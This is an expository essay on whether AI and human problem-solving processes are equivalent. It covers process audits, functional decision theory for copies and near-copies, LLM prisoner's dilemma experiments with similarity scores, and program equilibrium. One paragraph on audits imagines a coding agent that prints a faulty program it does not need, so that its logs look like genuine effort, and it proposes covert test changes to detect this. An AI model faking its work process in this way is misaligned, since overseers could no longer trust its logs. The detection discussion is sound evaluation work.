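Real heads can be harder to classify, because even in very small language models, heads that pass the behavioural test often follow other rules as well. In a four-layer model that completes documentation for Python code, one head acts partly as an induction head and partly as a head that attends to the previous token. So if heads in two language models both have high scores, we know that they do a similar job on repeated text, but not yet whether they do it by the same steps.

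### Measuring seven features of process

Richardson and colleagues propose "process audits" to measure the seven features behind their middle grade of equivalence. In these audits, people and machines do the same tasks and an auditor scores each feature.

| Feature | What an auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Trial and revision | Failed attempts that shape the final answer |
| Extension over time | Earlier work that changes later work on the same problem |
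| Engagement with uncertainty | Noticing that a problem is badly specified, and holding off from a confident answer |
| Feedback from the medium | A change of course when a proof, dataset or program behaves unexpectedly |
| Framing | Forming or revising a view of what the problem is |
| Accountability to others | Responding to the substance of an objection |
| Formation | Approaching new problems differently because of past work, even without notes |

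Richardson and colleagues distinguish systems that carry out a feature from systems that only display it. They judge that coding agents carry out trial and revision, because these agents run a program and edit it when it fails. They conclude that none of the nine kinds of AI system they consider frames its own problem. They hold that Centaur is at most weakly equivalent to people, with some similarity of process.

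The audits would score records of behaviour, such as a person's comments while thinking aloud and a machine's log of its steps. These records are more detailed than a final answer, but they are still outputs. If two systems match on all their drafts, revisions and objections, they meet the behavioural criterion in finer detail. Results from Rmus and colleagues, cited by Richardson and colleagues, suggest that this extra detail helps to tell people and machines apart. However, two systems with matching records may still have different mechanisms.

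An AI system can display a feature of a procedure, such as error correction, without carrying it out. Suppose one coding agent writes a faulty program, sees a test fail and corrects the fault. Another already has the correct program stored, but prints a faulty version first because its training rewarded logs that look like hard work. Their logs could be identical. An auditor could tell the agents apart by secretly changing the test so that it fails for a different reason. The first agent should look for the new fault, while the second might still print its stored correction.

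Interventions like this are better evidence than a log, because they show what the agent's next step depends on. A script as complete as the one in Block's machine could still pass these tests, but nobody could build one for a realistic programming task. Passing many varied tests would therefore be good evidence that the agent really responds to its failures. The tests wouldn't show how it does so, but Richardson and colleagues don't require that.

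Formation and extension over time require more than behaviour. Richardson and colleagues count them only if the solver itself carries its earlier work forward, rather than reading it back from stored notes. They propose testing this by deleting the notes and giving the solver a related problem. The test can show whether the improvement depends on the notes, but an auditor must first decide which parts of the system are notes and which are the solver. This can be hard even for an agent's memory files, since a scientist who works from a detailed notebook could also do much worse without it.

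For a machine, a researcher could look for some of the features inside the network. She might find the internal state that records a failed attempt, replace it with the state from a successful one, and see whether the next attempt changes. That would directly test whether the network uses its record of the failure. But she would need an alignment map, with the problems that brings, and she couldn't do the same experiment on a person.

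Richardson and colleagues present no results from full audits, so it is also unclear whether two auditors watching the same agent would agree on which features it carried out and which it only displayed.

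## Copies and near-copies in decision theory

Decision theorists study cases where what someone should do may depend on whether another system shares her decision procedure. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of oneself. Two players in separate rooms each choose to cooperate or defect, and each wants only to maximize her own points. The table gives one player's points.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
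|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| She defects | 5 | 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does. But if both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of the first, with the same information and the same way of deciding.

Causal decision theorists hold that she should judge each option by what it would cause. Her choice can't affect what happens in the other room, so they conclude that she should defect. Evidential decision theorists hold that she should choose the option that would be the best news. If she cooperates, her copy has almost certainly cooperated too, and she can expect 3 points. If she defects, she can expect 1, so they conclude that she should cooperate.

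*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) also recommends cooperating, but for a different reason. It treats a decision as the output of a mathematical function that takes a person's beliefs and goals and returns an action. She should ask which output of this function would lead to the best outcome. Her copy computes the same function, so they will either both cooperate or both defect, and she does better if both cooperate.

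### Subjunctive dependence

Yudkowsky and Soares call the link between the player and her copy "subjunctive dependence". When two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function. For example, two calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, even if their designs differ. Neither affects the other, but someone who sees the answer on one can be fairly sure what the other shows.

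This kind of dependence includes ordinary causal dependence, as when a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator shows. It excludes coincidences, such as a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both being pink, because the one in Tokyo would still have been pink if the one in Paris had been green.

The difference between the causal and functional theories is in what the player imagines changing. A causal decision theorist chooses the action a with the highest value of

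E[V | do(act = a)],

where V is the value of the outcome, E is the expected value, and "do" means setting a variable and recalculating only what it affects. A functional decision theorist instead uses

E[V | do(F = a)],

where F is the output of her decision function. Changing F changes her own action and everything else that depends on F, including her copy's action.

To use the second formula, she needs a graph showing which systems depend on F. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody knows how to infer such a graph from observation and experiment, and say this may be the theory's largest open problem. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Soares and Levinstein (2017) allow the twin to run "a close approximation" of the player's algorithm, but accept that a full theory would need an account of similarity between algorithms.

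She also has to imagine her function returning a different output from the one it returns, which is impossible. If the function returns "cooperate" for this input, that is a mathematical fact, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. Philosophers call a claim about what would follow from an impossibility a counterpossible.

### Which systems count

Two players can meet the behavioural criterion without computing the same function. A program that always cooperates gives the same output in this game as a player who thinks carefully and cooperates. But if she had defected, the program would still have cooperated and she would have got 5 points. A functional decision theorist who knows this will defect.

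Whether two systems are subjunctively dependent can depend on their history as well as on their present behaviour and mechanism. Suppose an engineer runs the player's program on 1,000 dilemmas and stores its choices in a lookup table. Someone else fills in a table by tossing coins and happens to get the same 1,000 entries. The tables are identical, but only the engineer's would have been different if the player's function had returned different choices. So on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, the player should treat the engineer's table like a copy of herself, but not the other one, even though both match her choices on all 1,000 dilemmas.

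The same question arises in Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expects the player to take only that box, and leaves it empty if she expects the player to also take an open box containing $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares recommend taking only the closed box, because an accurate predictor has a model of the player's decision function. But MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, points out that a predictor doesn't need such a model. If Scots tended to take one box and the English two, she could predict better than chance just by asking the player's nationality. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory would then recommend taking both boxes.

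An agent may also share a decision procedure with someone unexpected, such as a parent. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make his life miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory had recommended against having children, the man might never have existed, and he prefers a miserable life to none. Under this theory, he should therefore have children if his father's deliberation depended on the same function as his own, but not if they merely reached their decisions in similar ways.

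### MacAskill's objection

MacAskill also has a more general objection, that functional decision theory often gives no definite advice. It has three premises:

1. The theory's advice depends on which other systems run the player's algorithm and which are only correlated with her choice.
2. Which algorithm a physical process runs depends on how we interpret its inputs and outputs.
3. No fact makes one interpretation the correct one.

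If all three are true, no fact settles which systems run her algorithm, and so no fact settles what the theory recommends.

MacAskill supports the second and third premises with an example of two calculators, one ordinary and one from a foreign country. The foreign calculator shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't, so it displays −7336 for 6288 + 1048. If the sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and reverses the sign. If it means "positive", both calculators run the same algorithm and only the notation differs. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, with no deeper fact about which description is right.

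Suppose a faulty wire swaps the buttons in the copy's room, so that the copy defects when the player cooperates and cooperates when she defects. She gets 0 points if her function returns "cooperate" and 5 if it returns "defect", so she should defect. To work this out, she only has to know how the copy's action varies with hers, not whether the copy is running her algorithm with the outputs relabelled or a different algorithm. The example therefore doesn't show that the advice is undetermined.

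MacAskill expects the same problem to arise for any account of when one process depends on another in this way. His better example relies on the triviality arguments, which suggest that one physical system can run many algorithms at once. If part of the American economy happened to have the same structure as the player's algorithm, imagining a different output would mean imagining a different economy, so she would have to consider the effect on unemployment when choosing a box.

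Chalmers requires a mapping to hold for other inputs too, which would rule out some of these cases. But several mappings might still pass. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich also argue against a general rule for what counts as "the same algorithm", which is another reason to doubt that there is always a single answer.

### Does anyone else need such a fact?

Some defenders of the theory reply that we already need facts about which computations are happening for other purposes. According to computational theories of mind, whether an animal is suffering depends on the computations in its brain. Anthropic reasoning, which draws conclusions from the fact that one exists or is in a certain situation, can also require us to count the systems having the same thoughts.

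This is a good reply to someone who holds one of these views and rejects functional decision theory only because of MacAskill's third premise, but it has no force against someone who rejects all of these views. It also doesn't help a player find out whether her opponent runs her algorithm.

Another reply is that the dependence can be subjective. Bayesians accept that reasonable people can start with different probabilities. In the same way, a player's graph could represent her own view of what would change if her function returned something else. What she should do would then follow from her graph, even if no fact made the graph correct.

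The drawback is that two players with the same evidence and the same opponent could draw different graphs and make opposite choices without either being mistaken. When two people disagree about the probability that a coin lands heads, tossing it 1,000 times can bring their estimates closer together, but nobody can observe a mathematical function returning something other than what it returns.

### Avoiding impossible suppositions

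Schwarz asks why the player has to suppose a mathematical falsehood. Mathematicians often prove that something is false by supposing it and deriving a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction. If the player reasoned this way, she could conclude that the closed box would contain a million dollars, that it would be empty, and that it would contain a round square. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed, such as her function's answers in other games, when she supposes that it returns a different answer in this one.

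He suggests that she could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who chooses to cooperate here". This avoids supposing something impossible, since some agents do cooperate. But the problem of identity remains, because she would still have to decide whether the other player is the same kind of agent.

Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, points out that "the player's algorithm" has two readings. It can mean whichever algorithm she uses, much as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. She could have used a different algorithm, so imagining a different output doesn't require imagining anything impossible. The phrase can also mean the particular function she uses, whose outputs couldn't have been different. Kocurek argues that only someone certain which function she uses needs the second reading. People are rarely certain of this, but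 an AI system that could read its own source code might be.

Kocurek thinks that even these systems could reason about counterpossibles. For example, a system could temporarily reinterpret its own terms instead of imagining a world where mathematics is different. There are several other accounts, and he leaves open which is best. He also suggests that AI systems might learn by trial and error which ways of representing the dependencies lead to the best outcomes for them.

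For near-copies, the first reading raises a question researchers could investigate. Suppose a developer trains two models on mostly the same data, and both defect. To find out whether the second would have cooperated if the first had, the developer could change the data, retrain both, and see whether their choices change together. But the answer would depend on which data the developer changed, because changing the shared data might affect both models, while changing data that only the first model sees would affect only that model.

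Schwarz also describes how to get cooperation without any theory of copies, by designing players who care about each other. If the player values her twin's points as much as her own, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to her, mutual defection is worth 2, and the other two outcomes are worth 5 each. She then does better by cooperating whatever the twin does, so even a causal decision theorist would cooperate. This is a sensible way to build cooperative agents, but it doesn't tell a selfish player what to do.

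### Brothers, twins and new versions of a model

The 2026 post *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* raises the problem of near-copies. Its examples include a player's brother, an almost exact copy of the player, and two successive versions of a language model, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. The post argues that no fact could settle whether one version's function would have returned a different answer if the other's had, because the functions are different and the supposition is already mathematically impossible.

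The obvious solution is to use correlation, by asking how likely the second model is to cooperate if the first does, but this would make functional decision theory much more like evidential decision theory. Suppose a gene makes people more likely to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and the predictor only tests for the gene. Learning that her algorithm takes one box would make a player more confident that she doesn't have the gene, and therefore that the closed box is full. A rule based on correlation would tell her to take one box, but functional decision theorists want to ignore such correlations.

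One reply is that a player can sometimes prove that two different programs depend on each other. For example, she might be a program whose twin is the same program written in another language, one that differs only in swapping capital and small letters. She can prove that the translation never changes what the program does, so she can work out her twin's choice from her own. This handles differences that don't affect behaviour, but it doesn't help with two versions of Claude, which answer some questions differently.

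Defenders also reply that causal decision theory has a similar gap, because philosophers haven't fully explained causation either. But people can test many causal claims by experiment, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that there is no comparable method for subjunctive dependence that isn't causal.

The post also argues that if two methods of prediction always give the same result, it shouldn't matter which one the predictor uses. Suppose that a gene matches people's choices 99.9% of the time, and a simulation of each player is wrong in exactly the cases where the gene is. According to the post, functional decision theorists must take both boxes if the predictor tests for the gene, but only one if she runs the simulation. However, they could reasonably doubt that the simulation depends on the player's function, since it matches the gene even when the player's choice doesn't. If it doesn't depend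 on that function, they should take both boxes either way, but they would need to know how the simulation works to be sure.

MacAskill raises a related worry about borderline cases. If we gradually make a physical process more like a predictor, functional decision theory must at some point switch from recommending two boxes to one. Every decision theory has points where a tiny change reverses its recommendation, but the options are usually almost equally good there. If dependence is either present or absent, however, the value of cooperating with a near-copy could suddenly jump.

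A player could smooth out the jump by assigning a probability r to the near-copy's depending on her function. If she expects it to defect when it doesn't depend on her function, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth 1, so she should cooperate when r is above 1/3. If she expects it to cooperate in that case, cooperating is worth 3 and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so she should cooperate when r is above 1/2. This would work well if there were a fact about whether the near-copy depends on her function, but MacAskill denies that there is one.

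### The probability of a match

An evidential decision theorist doesn't have to ask whether the other player runs her algorithm. She only needs the probability q that the other player's choice will match hers. If q is the same whichever option she chooses, then cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth

q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q.

Cooperating is better when 3q is greater than 5 − 4q, or when q is above 5/7 (about 71%). The players' choices can match because of a shared algorithm, a shared upbringing or anything else. She can use the same calculation for a brother, a twin and a new version of a model, with a different q for each.

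The right q is hard to find. Suppose two players each cooperate 95% of the time, independently of each other. They match in 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of games, well above 5/7. But if one of them defects, the other is still 95% likely to cooperate. Cooperating is therefore worth 3 × 0.95 = 2.85, and defecting is worth 1 + 4 × 0.95 = 4.8. A high rate of agreement doesn't make cooperating the better choice unless each player is also less likely to cooperate when the other defects.

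She also has to choose which past cases to base her prediction on. If she and her counterpart have made the same choice in 90% of all their decisions but only 60% of their prisoner's dilemmas, the 90% figure supports cooperating and the 60% figure supports defecting. This is the generality problem again, though here she needs only a good prediction.

Functional decision theorists object that this approach also counts correlations that an agent has no control over. Soares and Levinstein give the example of a homeowner who hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest and accurate predictor knows whether the rumour is true and can predict whether she would pay $1,000 if asked. The predictor sends her a letter asking for the money only if she has no termites and will pay, or has termites and won't pay.

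When the letter arrives, an evidential decision theorist pays because paying is excellent evidence that she has no termites, even though it doesn't remove any. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and the predictor is never wrong. Someone who always refuses gets the letter only when she has termites, and loses an average of $10,000. Someone who always pays loses the same amount to termites, and also pays $1,000 the 99% of the time she has none, for an average loss of $10,990.

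A functional decision theorist refuses to pay, because the termites don't depend on her decision function. An evidential decision theorist would also refuse if she chose a policy before any letter arrived, so part of the problem comes from deciding after seeing the letter. But an evidential decision theorist still treats evidence about termites and evidence about a copy in the same way. A functional decision theorist has to separate them, which requires her to decide what counts as the same decision function.

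### Language models that receive a similarity score

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine language models that another player's decision-making was a certain percentage similar to their own, then had each model play a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They collected ten responses for each setting.

Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose fairly randomly throughout.

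The models' written reasoning suggests they interpreted the score in different ways. Many treated it as the probability that the other player would choose as they did. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, which makes cooperation better when the score is above 50%. A few assumed that the other player would otherwise do the opposite of what they did, which raises the threshold to 75%. Some models, such as GPT-5.4 mini, tended to reason like causal decision theorists and defect.

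Kundu and colleagues also define an equilibrium based on similarity. In the usual Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing her strategy while the others keep theirs. Here, each player assumes that if she changes her strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. When b is 0, this is a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players are exact copies and must choose whichever shared strategy is best for them. With the payoffs in the experiment, mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium when b is above 1/2. The definition takes b as given and doesn't include a way to measure similarity.

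The models weren't good at judging whether a score was relevant. When Kundu and colleagues told them the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, only two of the five models tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4, recognised it as noise. Even those two sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. Models also tended to rate each other as very similar after reading each other's answers and reasoning, including on a hard exam where their answers often differed. An evidential decision theorist with such a poor estimate of q would cooperate with the wrong players.

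Exact copies of an AI agent are probably rare in practice. Kundu and colleagues note that two agents would need the same underlying model, stored at the same numerical precision, with the same surrounding software and the same prompt. Even then, they might choose differently if they pick their words at random. If each copy independently cooperates with probability p, then with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 each can expect

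3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

points. This is highest when p is 1, so copies that choose p together should always cooperate. But if p happens to be 0.5, two exact copies will match only half the time.

### Programs that read each other's code

Computer scientists have found precise conditions for cooperation by studying games in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's code before choosing. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

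The simplest rule is to cooperate only with identical code. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, calls a program that follows this rule IsMeBot. Two IsMeBots get 3 points each, and anyone who submits a different program against IsMeBot gets at most 1, so two IsMeBots are in equilibrium. But if someone adds a comment to one copy, the two will defect against each other, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does.

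A program could cooperate with any program that computes the same function as it does, even if their code differs, but Rice's theorem implies that no program can always recognise such programs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) uses mathematical proof instead. It describes a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it and defects otherwise.

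Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one needs a proof that the other will cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) explains why. Let P be the statement that FairBot cooperates with FairBot. If P has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. The proof system can therefore prove "if P is provable, then P is true". According to Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any system of this kind that can prove such a statement can also prove P. So a proof of P exists, both FairBots find it, and they cooperate.

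The two FairBots don't need identical code. Let P now mean that the first cooperates and Q that the second does. If "P and Q" is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate. Löb's theorem then shows that "P and Q" is provable, provided the programs use the same proof system. FairBot will also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 points by defecting, because it checks only for a proof that the other program will cooperate, not whether the two share a procedure.

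The main limit is that FairBot needs a proof that its opponent will cooperate. A program might be certain to cooperate even though FairBot can't prove it. The argument above also sets no time limit on the search for a proof, but Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited time. Nobody has a practical way to prove how a large language model will respond to an opponent's code.

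In "Robust Program Equilibrium" (2019), Caspar Oesterheld replaced the proof with a simulation. With a small probability, such as 1%, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that choice. When two of these programs play each other, each simulates the other simulating it, and so on, until one of the simulated programs cooperates without running a further simulation. Each program up the chain copies that choice, so both cooperate. At 1%, this takes about 100 levels of simulation on average. The program works with any opponent whose code it can run, but it can be slow.

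These rules all require access to the other program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2022) let each player see only a single number for how similar the players are. They proved that this allows the same cooperative outcomes as letting players read each other's code, and found that simple machine-learning methods can learn to cooperate this way. Kundu and colleagues point out that Oesterheld and colleagues take the number as given and leave open how to measure it for real systems.

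The choice of measure matters because a player might copy the other in everything except this game. Suppose the score is the share of 100 test questions that two players answer differently, and one player cooperates if it is 5% or less. If the other gives all the same answers but defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the score might be 1%, or 0% if the test leaves out the dilemma. The defector would get 5 points and the cooperator 0. To prevent this, the measure has to give enough weight to how the players respond to the score itself.

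| Rule | What it requires | Differences it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| IsMeBot | identical source code | none, not even a comment |
| FairBot | a proof that the other program will cooperate | any that leave such a proof available |
| Oesterheld's simulation rule | that the other program cooperates when simulated | any, if the program can be run |
| Similarity threshold | a score close enough to identical | small differences in what the score measures, and any in what it leaves out |

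None of these rules determines whether two programs share an algorithm. IsMeBot can reject a program that uses the same algorithm because the program's code contains an extra comment, and FairBot can cooperate with a program that uses a completely different algorithm. Players can therefore sometimes cooperate safely without answering the question that functional decision theorists face, but they need to read or run each other's code, or have a similarity score they can trust.
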